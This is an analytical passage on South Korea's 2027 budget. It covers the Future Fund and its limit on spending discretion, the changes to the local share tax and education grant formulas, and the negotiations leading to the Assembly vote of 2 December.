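Consistency with other financial funds is a weak argument for a 30% limit. Most financial funds guarantee loans or provide insurance, so their spending depends on how many borrowers default, which nobody can plan a year ahead. The Future Fund would mostly pay for planned projects such as rental housing, scholarships and GPUs. It would also invest a large reserve, but so do some ordinary funds. Treating it like other funds that pay for projects would mean a 20% limit.

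Supporters had a better argument in the need for speed, because technology and its prices change quickly. In 2026, rising costs left the science ministry with about a third fewer GPUs than it had hoped to buy. A ministry in that position could use the discretion limit to buy more before prices rose again, instead of waiting months for a supplementary budget. The regions seem to have less need for speed, since the government wanted to give them three years to spend their subsidies.

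The PPP opposed the clause and the Fund itself. Seo and colleagues report that in August the party called the Fund a "loophole reservoir" that would let the government avoid the Assembly's control, while DP spokesperson Shin Hyun-young called it a reservoir for fiscal stability. A PPP official complained to Financial News that even a supplementary budget of 1 trillion won required a government speech, approval by a standing committee and the budget committee, and a plenary vote. The Future Fund could add more than that to a single large item without any of these steps.

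The Assembly would vote on the Fund's plan every year, so the official exaggerated by calling the Fund a second set of accounts that would bypass it. But lawmakers would know less about what they were approving, because if they voted for 6 trillion won, the government could spend anything from 4.2 to 7.8 trillion. This is acceptable for a small fund, where the range might be a few billion won.

With its majority, the DP would probably have approved most changes the government wanted. But with a vote required, ministers would still have had to explain each change in public, and the opposition would have had time to object. The law would also apply to later governments, and a limit on discretion is far more useful when the government lacks a majority.

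The PPP also complained that the Fund had no clear purpose and so differed little from the general account. Financial News reports that Park Seong-hoon, who led the planning ministry's task force on the Fund, did not deny this at the August forum but pointed to the Fund's ability to save money. That ability explains why the government wanted a fund, but a broad purpose also makes discretion over spending more valuable. A deposit insurance fund can spend 30% more only on deposit insurance, whereas the Future Fund covers young people, industry, regions and education.

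The Assembly's own staff shared some of these concerns. Their review for the finance committee found that the government would have wide discretion and the Assembly weak control, according to 이. One proposal in September would require the government to get the Assembly's approval for any major change to the Fund's purpose, 이 reports. This rule would cover cases that a percentage limit misses. For example, if a housing item contained both construction and cash support, the government could move money between them without changing the item's total.

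According to 김 and colleagues, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook told the budget committee on 4 November that the Assembly could discuss the 30% clause further if necessary. The government was evidently willing to bargain over it, and the parties later settled on 20%. 임 notes that the Fund's main items are so large that the government could still move a lot of money by itself.

### The share owed to local governments and schools

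South Korea's central government collects most taxes and passes on some of the money through two large transfers. Local governments receive the local share tax, which is 19.24% of domestic taxes. Provincial and metropolitan education offices, which run the public schools, receive an education grant of 20.79% of domestic taxes plus money from a separate education tax, according to asiae.co.kr. So about 40 won of every extra 100 won in domestic tax goes to local governments and schools.

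The draft kept the local share tax at 19.24% of domestic taxes, but mt.co.kr reports that the government wanted to subtract payments into the Future Fund from those taxes first. The government also wanted to end the link between the school grant and tax revenue, and calculate the grant from economic growth and pupil numbers instead.

The table gives estimates of what the existing percentages would have produced from the 158.5 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2027. It also shows the Fund accounts through which the government said it would support the regions and education.

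| Transfer | Share of domestic taxes | Amount from above-trend revenue (trillion won) | Related Fund account (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local share tax | 19.24% | 30.5 | Regions, 15.3 |
| Education grant | 20.79% | 33.0 | Education and talent, 10.1 |
| Total | 40.03% | about 63 | 25.4 |

Without these changes, the Fund could not be as large as 162.3 trillion won. The existing rules would have left the government about 95 trillion won of above-trend revenue to pay in, and its reserve would have been much smaller unless it cut the Fund's projects or borrowed more.

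The 30.5 trillion won loss is relative to the old rule and does not mean that local governments would have less than in 2026. The trend value of national taxes for 2027, about 426 trillion won, is 9% higher than the taxes assumed in the original 2026 budget, so the local share tax should still grow by roughly that much. The central government would keep the tax revenue above the trend.

Local governments also stood to lose their share of the excess revenue from 2026. At 19.24%, their share of the 56.2 trillion won in excess domestic taxes would have been 10.8 trillion won, the amount the parties later agreed to pay them. 이 (2026), in *초과 세수 10.8조 ‘지방 재정’ 지원… 여야 825조 예산안 합의*, quotes PPP floor leader Jeong Jeom-sig complaining that the government had tried to put even the local share tax into the Fund.

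The change would also affect good and bad years differently. Take the earlier example of a country whose domestic taxes would be 180 won if they followed their trend:

| Domestic taxes (won) | Local share tax, old rule (won) | Local share tax, draft rule (won) |
|---|---|---|
| 250, in a boom | 48.1 | 34.6 |
| 180, on trend | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 150, in a slump | 28.9 | 28.9, plus any support from the Fund |

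Local governments would no longer share in the gains of a boom but would still bear part of the losses in a slump. To compensate them, the government proposed amending the Local Share Tax Act so that it could give them extra support from the Fund, depending on economic and fiscal conditions. Under the old rule, local governments had a legal right to their share of the gains. The new support might be generous, but it would depend on a central government decision, probably made in a year when the central government was also short of money.

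Cities with large chip plants also benefit from the boom apart from the share tax, because they collect a local tax on company profits. Rural counties have few such companies and depend much more on transfers, so a smaller share tax hurts them most. The government can reply that this is why it wants an account for the regions.

### The new formula for schools

The government designed the education grant in 1971, when the country had many children and little money for schools. There are far fewer pupils now. Asia Business Daily reports a projection that the grant per pupil would rise from 12.14 million won in 2024 to 66.77 million in 2060 under the old formula. If the projection includes 2% annual inflation, the grant per pupil would still be about 2.7 times as high in real terms.

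The idea of breaking the tax link is older than the chip boom. Asia Business Daily's *Yejungcheo* describes a NABO proposal to raise the grant in line with nominal GDP (the size of the economy, not adjusted for inflation) and to slow its growth as the school-age share of the population shrinks. NABO expected this to save slightly more than 25 trillion won a year.

The government's formula works in a similar way. It starts from the previous year's grant and adjusts it for average economic growth over three years and for 35% of the average change in the school-age population. Suppose the grant is 100 won, the economy grows by 6% a year and the school-age population falls by 2%. Growth raises the grant to 106 won, and the fall in population reduces that by 0.7%, to about 105.3 won. If the formula produced less than the previous year's grant, the state would make up the difference.

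According to government estimates in Jung (2026), *Will education subsidy grants be cut by 20 trillion won next year?*, schools would receive 80.3 trillion won in 2027, up from 76.4 trillion in 2026 but below the about 100 trillion they would receive under the old formula. The difference of nearly 20 trillion won became the standard figure in the debate.

The August estimate is probably too low, because it predates the government's forecast of 584.4 trillion won in national taxes. An education grant of 100 trillion won implies taxes of about 530 trillion, assuming that the 2026 grant reflects the supplementary budget and that nearly all the extra revenue comes from domestic taxes. On the same assumptions, the government's forecast would have produced a grant of about 111 trillion won under the old formula, 31 trillion more than under the new one.

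Schools would still get part of the gains from the boom, because high chip prices raise nominal GDP, which increases the grant after a delay. The guarantee would then keep the grant from falling when chip prices do. A temporary boom could therefore raise school spending permanently, though by much less than under the old formula.

### Objections from the education offices

All 16 superintendents of education, who lead the education offices, boycotted a meeting of education budget chiefs on 25 August and demanded that the government keep the 20.79% link, according to Financial News' *Superintendents Nationwide Join Forces to Defend Education Grants* (2026). They counted 354 education organisations that had expressed concern or opposition.

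The superintendents mainly argued that costs do not fall in proportion to pupil numbers. A class that shrinks from 25 pupils to 20 still needs a teacher and a heated room. Schools also have new needs, such as digital and AI education, special education and mental health care. The superintendents noted that a record 396 teenagers had died by suicide the year before and that some schools still had no professional counsellor.

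The formula allows for this by counting only 35% of the fall in pupils, but the Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations thought that was too high. According to the federation's figures, reported in Financial News' *KFTA Calls Government Formula a "Desk-Bound Calculation That Ignores Reality"* (2026), labour costs averaged 75.4% of education office budgets over four years and were 82.9% in 2024. That leaves only about a fifth of spending that schools could easily reduce, so the federation wanted to count 20% of the fall.

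The percentage matters less than ending the grant's link to tax revenue. If the number of children fell by 3% a year, counting 20% of that decline instead of 35% would add about 0.3 trillion won to the grant in the first year. The gap would widen, but it would take decades to approach the 31 trillion won that schools would miss out on in 2027. The superintendents were still right to ask for evidence, because the government would use the percentage every year from then on.

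The starting amount also matters because each year's grant builds on the last, so a base that is 1 trillion won too low would reduce every later grant. The federation complained that the bill did not specify whether the government would use the original budget or the supplementary one to set the base. It also objected that the bill would remove an existing rule for adjusting the grant when staff costs jump, for example because schools need more teachers.

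The guarantee gives less protection than it seems to, because a grant that stays the same when prices rise by 2.8% buys about 2.7% less. This is not yet a problem for 2027, since the 5.1% increase should exceed inflation by more than two percentage points. The 2027 grant is a cut only in comparison with the old formula, which the education offices used as their baseline.

Nine superintendents went to the Assembly on 9 September to meet Kim Hee-jung, who chairs its education committee. Financial News' *Reform Plan for Local Education Finance Grants Reaches National Assembly* (2026) reports that they object, among other things, to the plan to apply the new rules to settlements for 2026 and earlier. These settlements give schools their share of excess revenue, which for 2026 would be about 11.7 trillion won. The objection is strong because the education offices became entitled to that share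 while the old law was in force.

They also complained about the speed, because the education ministry had allowed only five days for public comment on its bill. Chung Geun-sik, the superintendent for Seoul, said the Assembly must not change a 55-year-old system without proper discussion just because the bill was linked to the budget and could go to the plenary automatically.

The government argued that the reform would protect schools from sharp swings in revenue and free up money for universities, early childhood education and lifelong learning, according to Herald Business. Asia Business Daily reports that, in principle, the education offices cannot spend the grant on universities or adult education. In a boom, the old law therefore gives schools a great deal of money but provides nothing extra for the rest of education.

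The government could have solved this without ending the link between the education grant and tax revenue. Herald Business reports that the education ministry had earlier wanted to keep the 20.79% share and let the money also pay for preschools and universities. Another option was to cap the grant and save anything above the cap in a stabilisation fund for education. Either option would have kept the windfall within education, whereas under the Future Fund education has to compete for money with AI, housing and the regions.

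### Money by formula and money by project

The Fund would return money through its regional and education accounts, as government supporters could point out. Together these accounts hold 25.4 trillion won, about 40% of what the old formulas would have allocated from above-trend revenue. That figure overstates the return because some of the money is held in reserve, and many of the Fund's projects were moved from other parts of the budget, so the regions and universities were already receiving some of the money.

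The recipients also differ. The education and talent account pays mainly for universities, students and young children. A primary school that loses part of its grant does not benefit from a scholarship at a regional university, even if the scholarship is a better use of public money.

A local government can spend the share tax as its own council decides. A ministry chooses the purpose of project money, and the local government often has to pay part of the project's cost. In the rural basic income trial, the state would pay only half the cost, so the provinces and counties would have to provide more than 1 trillion won. Counties that joined would need more money of their own just as the government limited the growth of their main source of it.

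Project money has advantages because the government can direct it to the places in greatest need and ask for results. Critics of the education grant accuse the education offices of lax management and handouts in years when the formula gives them more than they can use. Any group of local authorities would struggle to spend a sudden 30 trillion won well, and they could face the same problem as the central government if they used temporary revenue for permanent programmes.

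A formula is more predictable than project funding in one respect, because nobody has to apply for the money or persuade a minister each year. The amount changes with tax revenue, but local governments keep their right to a share until the Assembly changes the law, whereas a project can end with any annual budget. Local officials planning a bus network or a care service for ten years could reasonably prefer less money from the share tax to more money from temporary projects.

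The Assembly would also gain some power from the change. It sets the percentages for the two transfers in law but has little say over how local governments and schools spend the money. Once the same money goes through the Future Fund, lawmakers vote every year on the projects it pays for and can seek some for their own districts. They may have disliked the government's 30% discretion, but they had less reason to dislike a fund that moved spending decisions from county councils and education offices to Seoul.

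## What changed before the vote of 2 December

The Assembly cut 6.2 trillion won from the draft budget and added 10.3 trillion, raising total expenditure to 825.0 trillion won (about $620 billion). The PPP had asked for a cut of at least 30 trillion won and at first wanted no Future Fund. It agreed to a larger budget and a larger Fund in exchange for tighter limits on the Fund's projects, slightly less borrowing and more money for local governments.

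### A month of stalled committees

The review opened on 30 October with the budget committee's hearing, where outside experts such as Yang Jun-mo called for less debt and Jeong Tae-ho of the DP defended the Fund. The parties spent most of the next four weeks arguing about procedure. The finance committee had to examine the bill that would create the Fund, and the budget committee had to examine the Fund's spending. The DP wanted the finance committee to pass the bill first so that the budget committee could then review the 45.4 trillion won of projects, according to *'예산 시한' 엿새 앞⋯여·야, 최대 쟁점 '미래 기금' 평행선* (조, 2026).

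The PPP's members of the finance committee refused. On 15 November they called for a halt to the review and set five conditions:

- repay government bonds first
- leave the transfers to local governments and schools as they were
- re-examine all of the Fund's projects
- strengthen the Assembly's control over the Fund
- stop the Fund from undermining the Public Capital Management Fund, through which the government borrows

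Two days later, the DP's members offered to discuss the Fund's rules, parliamentary control and money for schools. They said lawmakers had a duty to improve the plan rather than refuse to consider it.

On 19 November the finance committee approved its part of the budget with DP votes. PPP members had walked out, according to 이데일리. They complained that the committee had included money for two other new funds, one for export finance and one to encourage whistleblowing, before the Assembly had passed the laws to create them. 조 reports that the PPP members expected the DP to treat the Future Fund the same way. The complaint had some merit, because lawmakers should normally create a fund before they finance it. But the PPP was also demanding a halt to the review, which made it harder to pass the Fund's law in time.

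The budget subcommittee did not reach the Fund until 26 November, six days before the deadline. Song Eon-seog of the PPP joked that people could not tell whether it was a future response fund or a "future deprivation fund". By then the PPP was asking the government to use half the extra revenue to repay bonds. Park Jie-won of the DP replied that this would shock the bond market, and that the consolidated fiscal balance was in greater surplus than ever. The surplus was a poor reason to reject the demand, because it belongs to the social security funds.

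By 29 November there was talk that the DP would pass the budget alone (최 and 권, 2026, *사흘앞 시한에도 미래기금 평행선…與, 예산안 단독 처리 나서나*). Relations between the parties were also deteriorating because the DP was considering impeaching the chief justice, Jo Hee-dae, once the budget had passed, and some in the PPP wanted to boycott the Assembly altogether.

### The deadlock of 1 December

The two floor leaders, Han Byung-do of the DP and Jeong Jeom-sig of the PPP, met several times on 1 December. Their senior deputies joined them in the morning. In the afternoon, the two parties' lead members on the budget committee, Jeong Tae-ho and Yoo Sang-bum, continued the talks with a vice minister from the planning ministry. The parties had made progress on ordinary cuts and additions but not on the Fund.

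*예산안 D-1, 담판 나선 여야 지도부…‘미래기금’에 막판까지 진통* (최, 김 and colleagues, 2026) identifies three open questions: how much local share tax the regions would lose, how far the government should reduce bond sales, and how much of the Fund's spending it could change without a vote. Lim Lee-ja, the PPP's policy chief, said the party's three principles were clear and cited the 30.5 trillion won that local governments stood to lose.

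The DP also faced pressure from People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a large civic group that is usually more sympathetic to the party's policies. PSPD told the DP not to dismiss criticism of the Fund as obstruction. According to *민주당에 경고등 켠 참여연대 "미래대응기금 비판 '발목잡기'로 치부 말라"* (최, 2026), PSPD thought the Fund weakened both the Assembly's control over public money and the financial independence of local governments. At that day's cabinet meeting, Lee asked the parties to cooperate so that the government could prepare for the new year.

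The DP had the votes to pass a budget without the PPP, so the PPP risked losing everything it had negotiated. The DP had less to lose, but a one-sided vote would have made the Fund easier for a later government to disown.

### The deal and the vote

Han and Jeong announced an agreement on the morning of 2 December. *與野, 2년 연속 예산안 법정시한 내 '극적 합의'* (라, 2026) lists its terms. The parties would raise total expenditure by 4.1 trillion won without selling more bonds, cut planned bond sales by 17.5 trillion instead of 12.5 trillion, and give local governments 15.8 trillion. They would also lower the discretion limit from 30% to 20% and let the government repay bonds from the Fund's spare money. According to 문, Lee wrote on X that the agreement was a heartwarming sight he had not seen for some time.

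The parties had hoped to vote at 6 p.m., but officials first had to enter the agreed changes into the budget line by line. The Assembly passed the Future Fund Act and a set of tax bills, then voted on the budget at about 11:38 p.m., some twenty minutes before the deadline. The figures below come from 곽 (2026), *법정시한 20분전…국회, '4조 순증' 역대최대 예산안 처리*.

| Vote | Present | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
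| Future Fund Act | 262 | 156 | 95 | 9 |
| Income Tax Act | 253 | 142 | 97 | 14 |
| Budget | 251 | 181 | 34 | 36 |
| Plans of the public funds | 249 | 177 | 32 | 40 |

The votes in the first row add up to 260, two fewer than the number present.

More than a quarter of the lawmakers present did not support the budget, a high share for a deal between the two largest parties. The Rebuilding Korea Party had announced that it would abstain, and Jeong Hye-kyung of the Progressive Party and Chun Ha-ram of the Reform Party spoke against the budget on the floor. But these parties are too small to account for all 70 lawmakers who opposed the budget or abstained. Parties other than the DP, the PPP and their satellites won 17 seats in 2024, and they gained a few more when members elected through the DP's satellite returned to their own parties. At least 40 of the 70 must therefore have belonged to the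 DP or the PPP, presumably most of them to the PPP.

The vote on the Future Fund Act suggests a deeper split. 곽 names only two DP members who abstained, Ko Min-jung and Baek Seung-ah. If few DP members voted against the Act, about 70 or more of the 95 votes against it came from the PPP, which would be most of the party. The budget then received 25 more votes than the Act, although fewer lawmakers took part, so at least 25 lawmakers voted for the budget but not for the Act. Many PPP members were apparently willing to accept the spending, or at least let it pass, but not to vote for the Fund, which their floor leader had helped to amend.

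### The draft and the final budget

Most of the final figures below appear in 박's report. The final deficit comes from 권 (2026), *나랏빚 1500조 시대… “향후 세수 감소 땐 지출 감당 안 돼”*.

| | Draft | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenditure (trillion won) | 820.9 | 825.0 | +4.1 |
| Growth on the original 2026 budget | 12.8% | 13.3% | +0.5 points |
| Managed deficit (trillion won) | about 3 to 4 | 7.8 | about +4 |
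| National debt (trillion won) | 1,519.8 | 1,509.5 | −10.3 |
| Debt ratio | 48.3% | 48.0% | −0.3 points |
| Reduction in bond sales (trillion won) | 12.5 | 17.5 | +5.0 |
| Future Fund (trillion won) | 162.3 | 201.5 | +39.2 |
| Future Fund projects (trillion won) | 45.4 | 39.0 | −6.4 |
| Future Fund reserve (trillion won) | 104.4 | 129.2 | +24.8 |
| Discretion limit | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The Assembly usually trims the government's proposal. The last budget it passed that was larger than the draft was for 2022, five years earlier (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*). Lawmakers got a little over a third of the 28.5 trillion won in additions they had requested. The net increase is only about 0.1% of GDP, but it came two weeks after the IMF recommended a tighter budget.

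The managed deficit grew because the parties paid for the extra spending with money the Fund would otherwise have saved. Spending adds to the deficit, and using savings does not count as revenue. Subtracting the additional 4.1 trillion won from the final deficit leaves 3.7 trillion won, or 0.1% of GDP, which matches the draft.

Projected debt for the end of 2027 fell by about 10 trillion won, twice the extra cut in bond sales. The PPP said debt would rise by 5 trillion won less than the planned 107 trillion. If so, it will rise by about 102 trillion to 1,509.5 trillion, from about 1,407.5 trillion at the end of 2026 rather than the draft's 1,412.8 trillion. The government probably used some of 2026's excess revenue to sell about 5 trillion won less in bonds that year, and will use the Fund to sell another 5 trillion less in 2027.

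### Why the Fund grew while its projects shrank

The Fund grew by 39.2 trillion won because chip companies had paid more tax in 2026 than the government expected, and the Assembly let most of that money into the Fund. Lawmakers reduced the projects separately. 임 explains how much of the excess revenue was left for the Fund:

| | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Fund in the draft | 162.3 |
| Excess domestic taxes of 2026 | +56.2 |
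| Reduction in bond sales | −5.0 |
| Local governments' share | −10.8 |
| Shortfalls in other accounts and further adjustments | about −1.2 |
| Final Fund | 201.5 |

The 1.2 trillion won in the fifth row is the difference needed to reach the final total. 임 reports that the government would deduct such shortfalls but gives no amount.

The Fund's planned use of the 201.5 trillion won is harder to account for. In the draft, projects, lower bond sales and the reserve added up exactly to the total. In the final version they add up to 185.7 trillion, which leaves 15.8 trillion unaccounted for. The match with the 15.8 trillion won in support for local governments is probably a coincidence, because 10.8 trillion of that support comes out of the excess revenue before it reaches the Fund.

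Transfers to other parts of the budget are a better explanation. The Fund's projects fell by 6.4 trillion won while total expenditure rose by 4.1 trillion, so the other accounts and funds must spend 10.5 trillion more than in the draft. The Future Fund will also transfer 5 trillion won of its spare money to the Housing and Urban Fund, which finances public housing. Together these amounts total 15.5 trillion, within 0.3 trillion of the gap. Money transferred between government funds does not count as project spending, and it is no longer part of the reserve.

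If this is right, the Future Fund still pays indirectly for much of what the Assembly removed from it. Its own project spending is smaller, and in its first year it has also become a source of money for the rest of the budget.

Debt minus the reserve is now 1,380.3 trillion won, 35 trillion less than in the draft. Almost all of the improvement comes from 2026 tax revenue. The government already expected most of that money in September but left it out of the draft, so neither party can take much credit for the improvement.

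### Repaying bonds from the reserve

The parties added a clause to the Future Fund Act that lets the government use the Fund's spare money to repay its bonds. According to 박, the discretion limit does not apply to these repayments, so ministers could use far more than 20% of an item for them without another Assembly vote.

The clause gives the PPP part of what it wanted but requires nothing of the government, which may invest the whole 129.2 trillion won or, in theory, use all of it to repay debt and bring the debt ratio down to about 44%. The only certain concession for 2027 is the extra 5 trillion won cut in bond sales, less than 5% of the reserve that Jeong had wanted to spend on debt at the start of November. 김 (2026) points out in *국채 발행 17.5조 줄인다지만…세수 호황에도 늘어나는 나랏빚* that the debt still grows during a tax boom.

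The clause may become more useful if long-term interest rates jump, because the government could buy back bonds quickly without first changing the Fund's plan, as it previously had to. The government might also buy back bonds before a debt figure becomes politically awkward, then borrow again a few months later. The law would have been stronger if it had required a minimum repayment in years of high revenue.

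### The eleven programmes that left the Fund

The Assembly moved 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion won out of the Fund. The general account will pay for the basic child allowance and the grants for births and marriages, and the Housing and Urban Fund will pay for rental housing for young people. The other programmes include relocating public institutions to the regions and supporting the reform of such institutions.

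Lawmakers also made smaller changes to what remained. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산 국회 본회의 통과…정부안 대비 4.1조 순증(종합)* (이, 한 and 우, 2026) reports that the Assembly cut 1.2 trillion won from 34 projects and put 1.8 trillion into new or larger ones. The PPP put the cut at 1.5 trillion, but the lower figure fits the final total better. The party also said that the government could not even establish the total cost of some of the projects, such as housing for young people.

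The largest new project is 1 trillion won to repair old school buildings, including toilets, and replace desks and chairs. These occasional expenses suit a fund with temporary income better than the child allowance did. The project also returns a little money to schools, whose grant the government wanted to separate from the tax boom. 라's list of the terms contains no change to the new formula for that grant.

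The youth account changed most. The draft gave it a total of 13.3 trillion won, including some reserve, and it now has 6.4 trillion won for projects. The growth engines account has 13.7 trillion, the regions account 9.8 trillion, and the education and talent account 9.0 trillion.

Moving the family programmes makes the Fund look more like an investment fund, which was one of the critics' main demands. It does not make the programmes cheaper, and the Assembly widened the child allowance and the birth grant to cover more babies born from January 2027. Families no longer depend on a fund that may run out of new money, but the general account has taken on a permanent cost in return for a transfer that may be temporary. 박 also reports a criticism that the government had evidently not asked whether these programmes needed the Fund.

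### Money for local governments

Local governments will receive 15.8 trillion won in support. The draft already contained 5 trillion, and the parties added 10.8 trillion from excess 2026 revenue. The government will distribute the added money in the same way as the local share tax, so councils can spend it as they choose.

The PPP announced that it had "restored" 10 trillion won of the share tax. This is accurate compared with the government's plan, but the 10.8 trillion won is only the share of 2026's excess taxes that was already due under the old law. The PPP had also demanded 30.5 trillion won for 2027's above-trend revenue. The agreement does not include that amount, and it leaves the government free to exclude payments into the Fund when calculating the share tax in later years.

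The regions are still much better off than they would have been under the draft. They can plan on 10.8 trillion won in 2027, but not in 2028. That year, they will have to argue for their share again or hope that tax revenue grows quickly without exceeding the trend.

### Where the additions went

Each party published its own list of successes. The larger items reported by 곽 and by 이 and colleagues account for roughly 8 trillion of the 10.3 trillion won, if none overlap.

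| Addition | Amount (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Farmland for the state to buy and lease to farmers | 1.24 |
| Loans and debt relief for small firms and people on low incomes | 1.2 |
| Local gift vouchers | 1.11 |
| Jobs and training | 1.1 |
| School buildings | 1.0 |
| Compensation for losses under the cap on fuel prices | 1.0 |
| Public rental housing and help for people in poor housing | 0.6 |
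| Childcare | 0.5 |
| Discounts on farm and fishery products | 0.42 |

The vouchers, a favourite of Lee's party, are sold to residents at a discount for use in local shops. The state helps pay for the discount. The Assembly raised the planned issue by 7 trillion won to 32.6 trillion. If people use the vouchers for shopping they would have done anyway, small shops gain at the expense of large ones, but total demand rises by less than the amount issued.

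The PPP secured the farmland money, 165 billion won for firefighters' equipment and support, and scholarships for another 20,000 students in the regions. Both parties supported higher payments to veterans. Lawmakers also cut 677 billion won from spending in foreign currencies, citing the exchange rate.

The list mixes one-off and recurring spending. The state could resell the farmland it buys, while the higher childcare payments will continue every year. Little on the list would raise the economy's capacity soon. The parties had argued all month about fiscal discipline and investment in the future, but they spent most of the new money on household support, farms and local shops.

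### What happened to AI and chips

The negotiations left spending on AI and chips almost unchanged. The government's R&D budget fell by about 75 billion won, or 0.2%, according to *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026).

| | Draft (trillion won) | Final (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Ten strategic technologies | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| AI research within these | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.4 | 9.4 |
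| Future Fund's growth engines account | 14.2 | 13.7 |

Rounding exaggerates some of these changes. AI research seems to have lost 100 billion won, more than the whole R&D budget lost, so the true cut was probably smaller unless lawmakers added money elsewhere in that budget.

The science ministry's total also helps show whether the Assembly cut funding for the Korean frontier model, for which the draft set aside 4.7 trillion won. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) gives the ministry's draft AI budget as 9.4211 trillion won, including 5.6 trillion for leading AI models and technology. After the vote, 김 still put the ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion. If that figure is correctly rounded, the total fell by no more than about 70 billion won. The Assembly could have made a large cut to the 10,000 GPUs only by giving nearly all the money it cut to the ministry's other AI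 programmes, which seems unlikely.

The growth engines account lost about 0.5 trillion won, or 3.5%. It pays for more than AI, so the cut may not have affected technology spending. The account's share of project spending still rose from 31% to 35%, because the family programmes left the Fund.

Lawmakers also made a few small additions: 15 billion won for military swarms of AI-controlled drones, 3.4 billion for using AI to find security weaknesses, and 23.7 billion for security at the agency that runs the government's data centres.

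None of the three questions that held up the deal on 1 December was about AI. PPP lawmakers had criticised how the science ministry planned to choose a developer for the frontier model, and wanted to abolish the ministry's small in-house development unit. But cutting technology spending would have been awkward for them, because their party had also complained that the Fund spent too little on chips. As a result, the newest and perhaps riskiest part of the budget received less attention in the final talks than a percentage limit on spending.

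### How the parties judged the result

The DP stressed that the Assembly had met the constitutional deadline for the second year running, and for only the fourth time since it introduced automatic referral to the plenary in 2014. Kim Min-seok, the party's leader, said the budget combined future growth, help for ordinary people and sound public finances (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The party also claimed to have secured 20.6 trillion won for "growth for all". That is twice the total additions, so it must include money already in the draft or money that does not count as new expenditure.

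The PPP described its agreement as a magnanimous decision and admitted that there were limits to what a minority party could achieve. It emphasised the 5 trillion won cut in deficit bonds and the money for local governments. It did not get its large spending cut, and it had to accept the Fund. *與, 정부 미래기금 지켜내고… 野 ‘통제 강화·부채 축소’ 절충* (박, 2026) also notes a view that agreement between the parties does not settle whether the extra 4.1 trillion won was justified. The concessions were still worth having for a party with barely a third of the seats, though they were much smaller than its campaign against the budget had implied.

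The presidential office praised both parties for meeting the deadline and thanked them for passing the Fund's law together, 문 reports. Many PPP members, however, seem to have voted against that law. The office also presented the 5 trillion won cut in bond sales as a sign of sounder finances. Only a few days earlier, it had opposed using much more of the reserve to reduce bond sales.

PSPD welcomed the money for childcare, jobs, housing and the regions but thought welfare spending was still too low. It objected more strongly to the tax bills that passed the same night. The Assembly raised the national property tax deduction for people who live in the only home they own from 1.2 to 1.4 billion won, and postponed a tax on cryptocurrency gains for two more years. PSPD called the higher deduction a tax cut for owners of expensive homes. Four DP members, among them Park Ju-min and Jin Sung-joon,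 abstained on the income tax bill. The changes are small compared with the chip windfall, but they narrow the ordinary tax base in a year when the government already relies heavily on two companies.

### The complaint about closed talks

Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the Rebuilding Korea Party, objected to how the two large parties had reached their agreement. Kim said the finance committee had in effect stopped reviewing the Fund's bill, and the budget subcommittee had passed its unresolved items to a smaller, informal group that keeps no minutes. The two floor leaders then settled the rest in private. They decided on more than 10 trillion won of additions, but their written agreement did not list how much each project would receive.

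Kim feared that only the big parties' "slip budgets" would survive. This is a Korean expression for favours that lawmakers request on slips of paper. Jeong Hye-kyung of the Progressive Party complained that smaller parties had no way to get their demands considered. The Rebuilding Korea Party abstained instead of voting against the budget because it did not want to block the increases for childcare, education and children.

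Negotiators can make concessions more easily in private, and Han and Jeong might not have reached a deal in front of cameras. The final budget also gave the amounts that their agreement left out. But officials were still working on the figures that evening, so most lawmakers probably had little time to study them before voting close to midnight. Without minutes, voters cannot find out who asked for an item or what another party received in return.

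The complaint is especially awkward for the PPP, whose members had said for weeks that the government should not be able to change the Fund's spending without the Assembly's scrutiny. Yet its leaders helped settle 10.3 trillion won of additions in private talks that most of the Assembly could not follow. The DP, which had told the PPP in November that lawmakers should discuss the Fund thoroughly, accepted the same arrangement. Publishing a short record of each late addition and the member who proposed it would have answered much of the criticism without ending private negotiations.

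### Economists on the deal and the 20% limit

The economists quoted by 박 disagreed about the result. Hwang Sung-hyun and Kim Woo-cheol repeated their objection that the government was borrowing while it built up savings. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University thought the chip boom had given South Korea a lucky chance to repay debt and prepare for future pension costs, and that both should come before the Fund. Other experts called the deal a reasonable compromise. They liked that the government would have money for structural changes to the economy, that the Assembly had gained more control, and that the reserve could still respond to economic conditions.

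Hong was not satisfied with the lower discretion limit and asked whether 20% was a small amount. On the final figures, the government can raise the Fund's project spending by up to 7.8 trillion won without a vote, down more than two-fifths from 13.6 trillion in the draft, partly because the projects shrank. The 7.8 trillion won is still nearly twice the net increase that the two parties negotiated until the last day.

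임 notes that single items are also large. Ministers could add 1 trillion won to a 5 trillion won item by themselves, enough to pay for the school repairs that the Assembly had just approved as a major addition. PSPD welcomed the lower limit but thought the basic problem of government discretion remained.

Under the limit, the government could not double the rental housing budget or the frontier model's funding without returning to the Assembly, unless these were small parts of a much larger item. The limit restrains total spending less, because ministers may raise many items in the same year and have a reserve of 129.2 trillion won to pay for the increases. The parties could have kept the 20% limit for moving money between items but required a vote for any increase in the Fund's total project spending. Ministers could then have covered a rise in GPU prices by delaying other spending, but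 they would have needed the Assembly's consent to draw more from the reserve.
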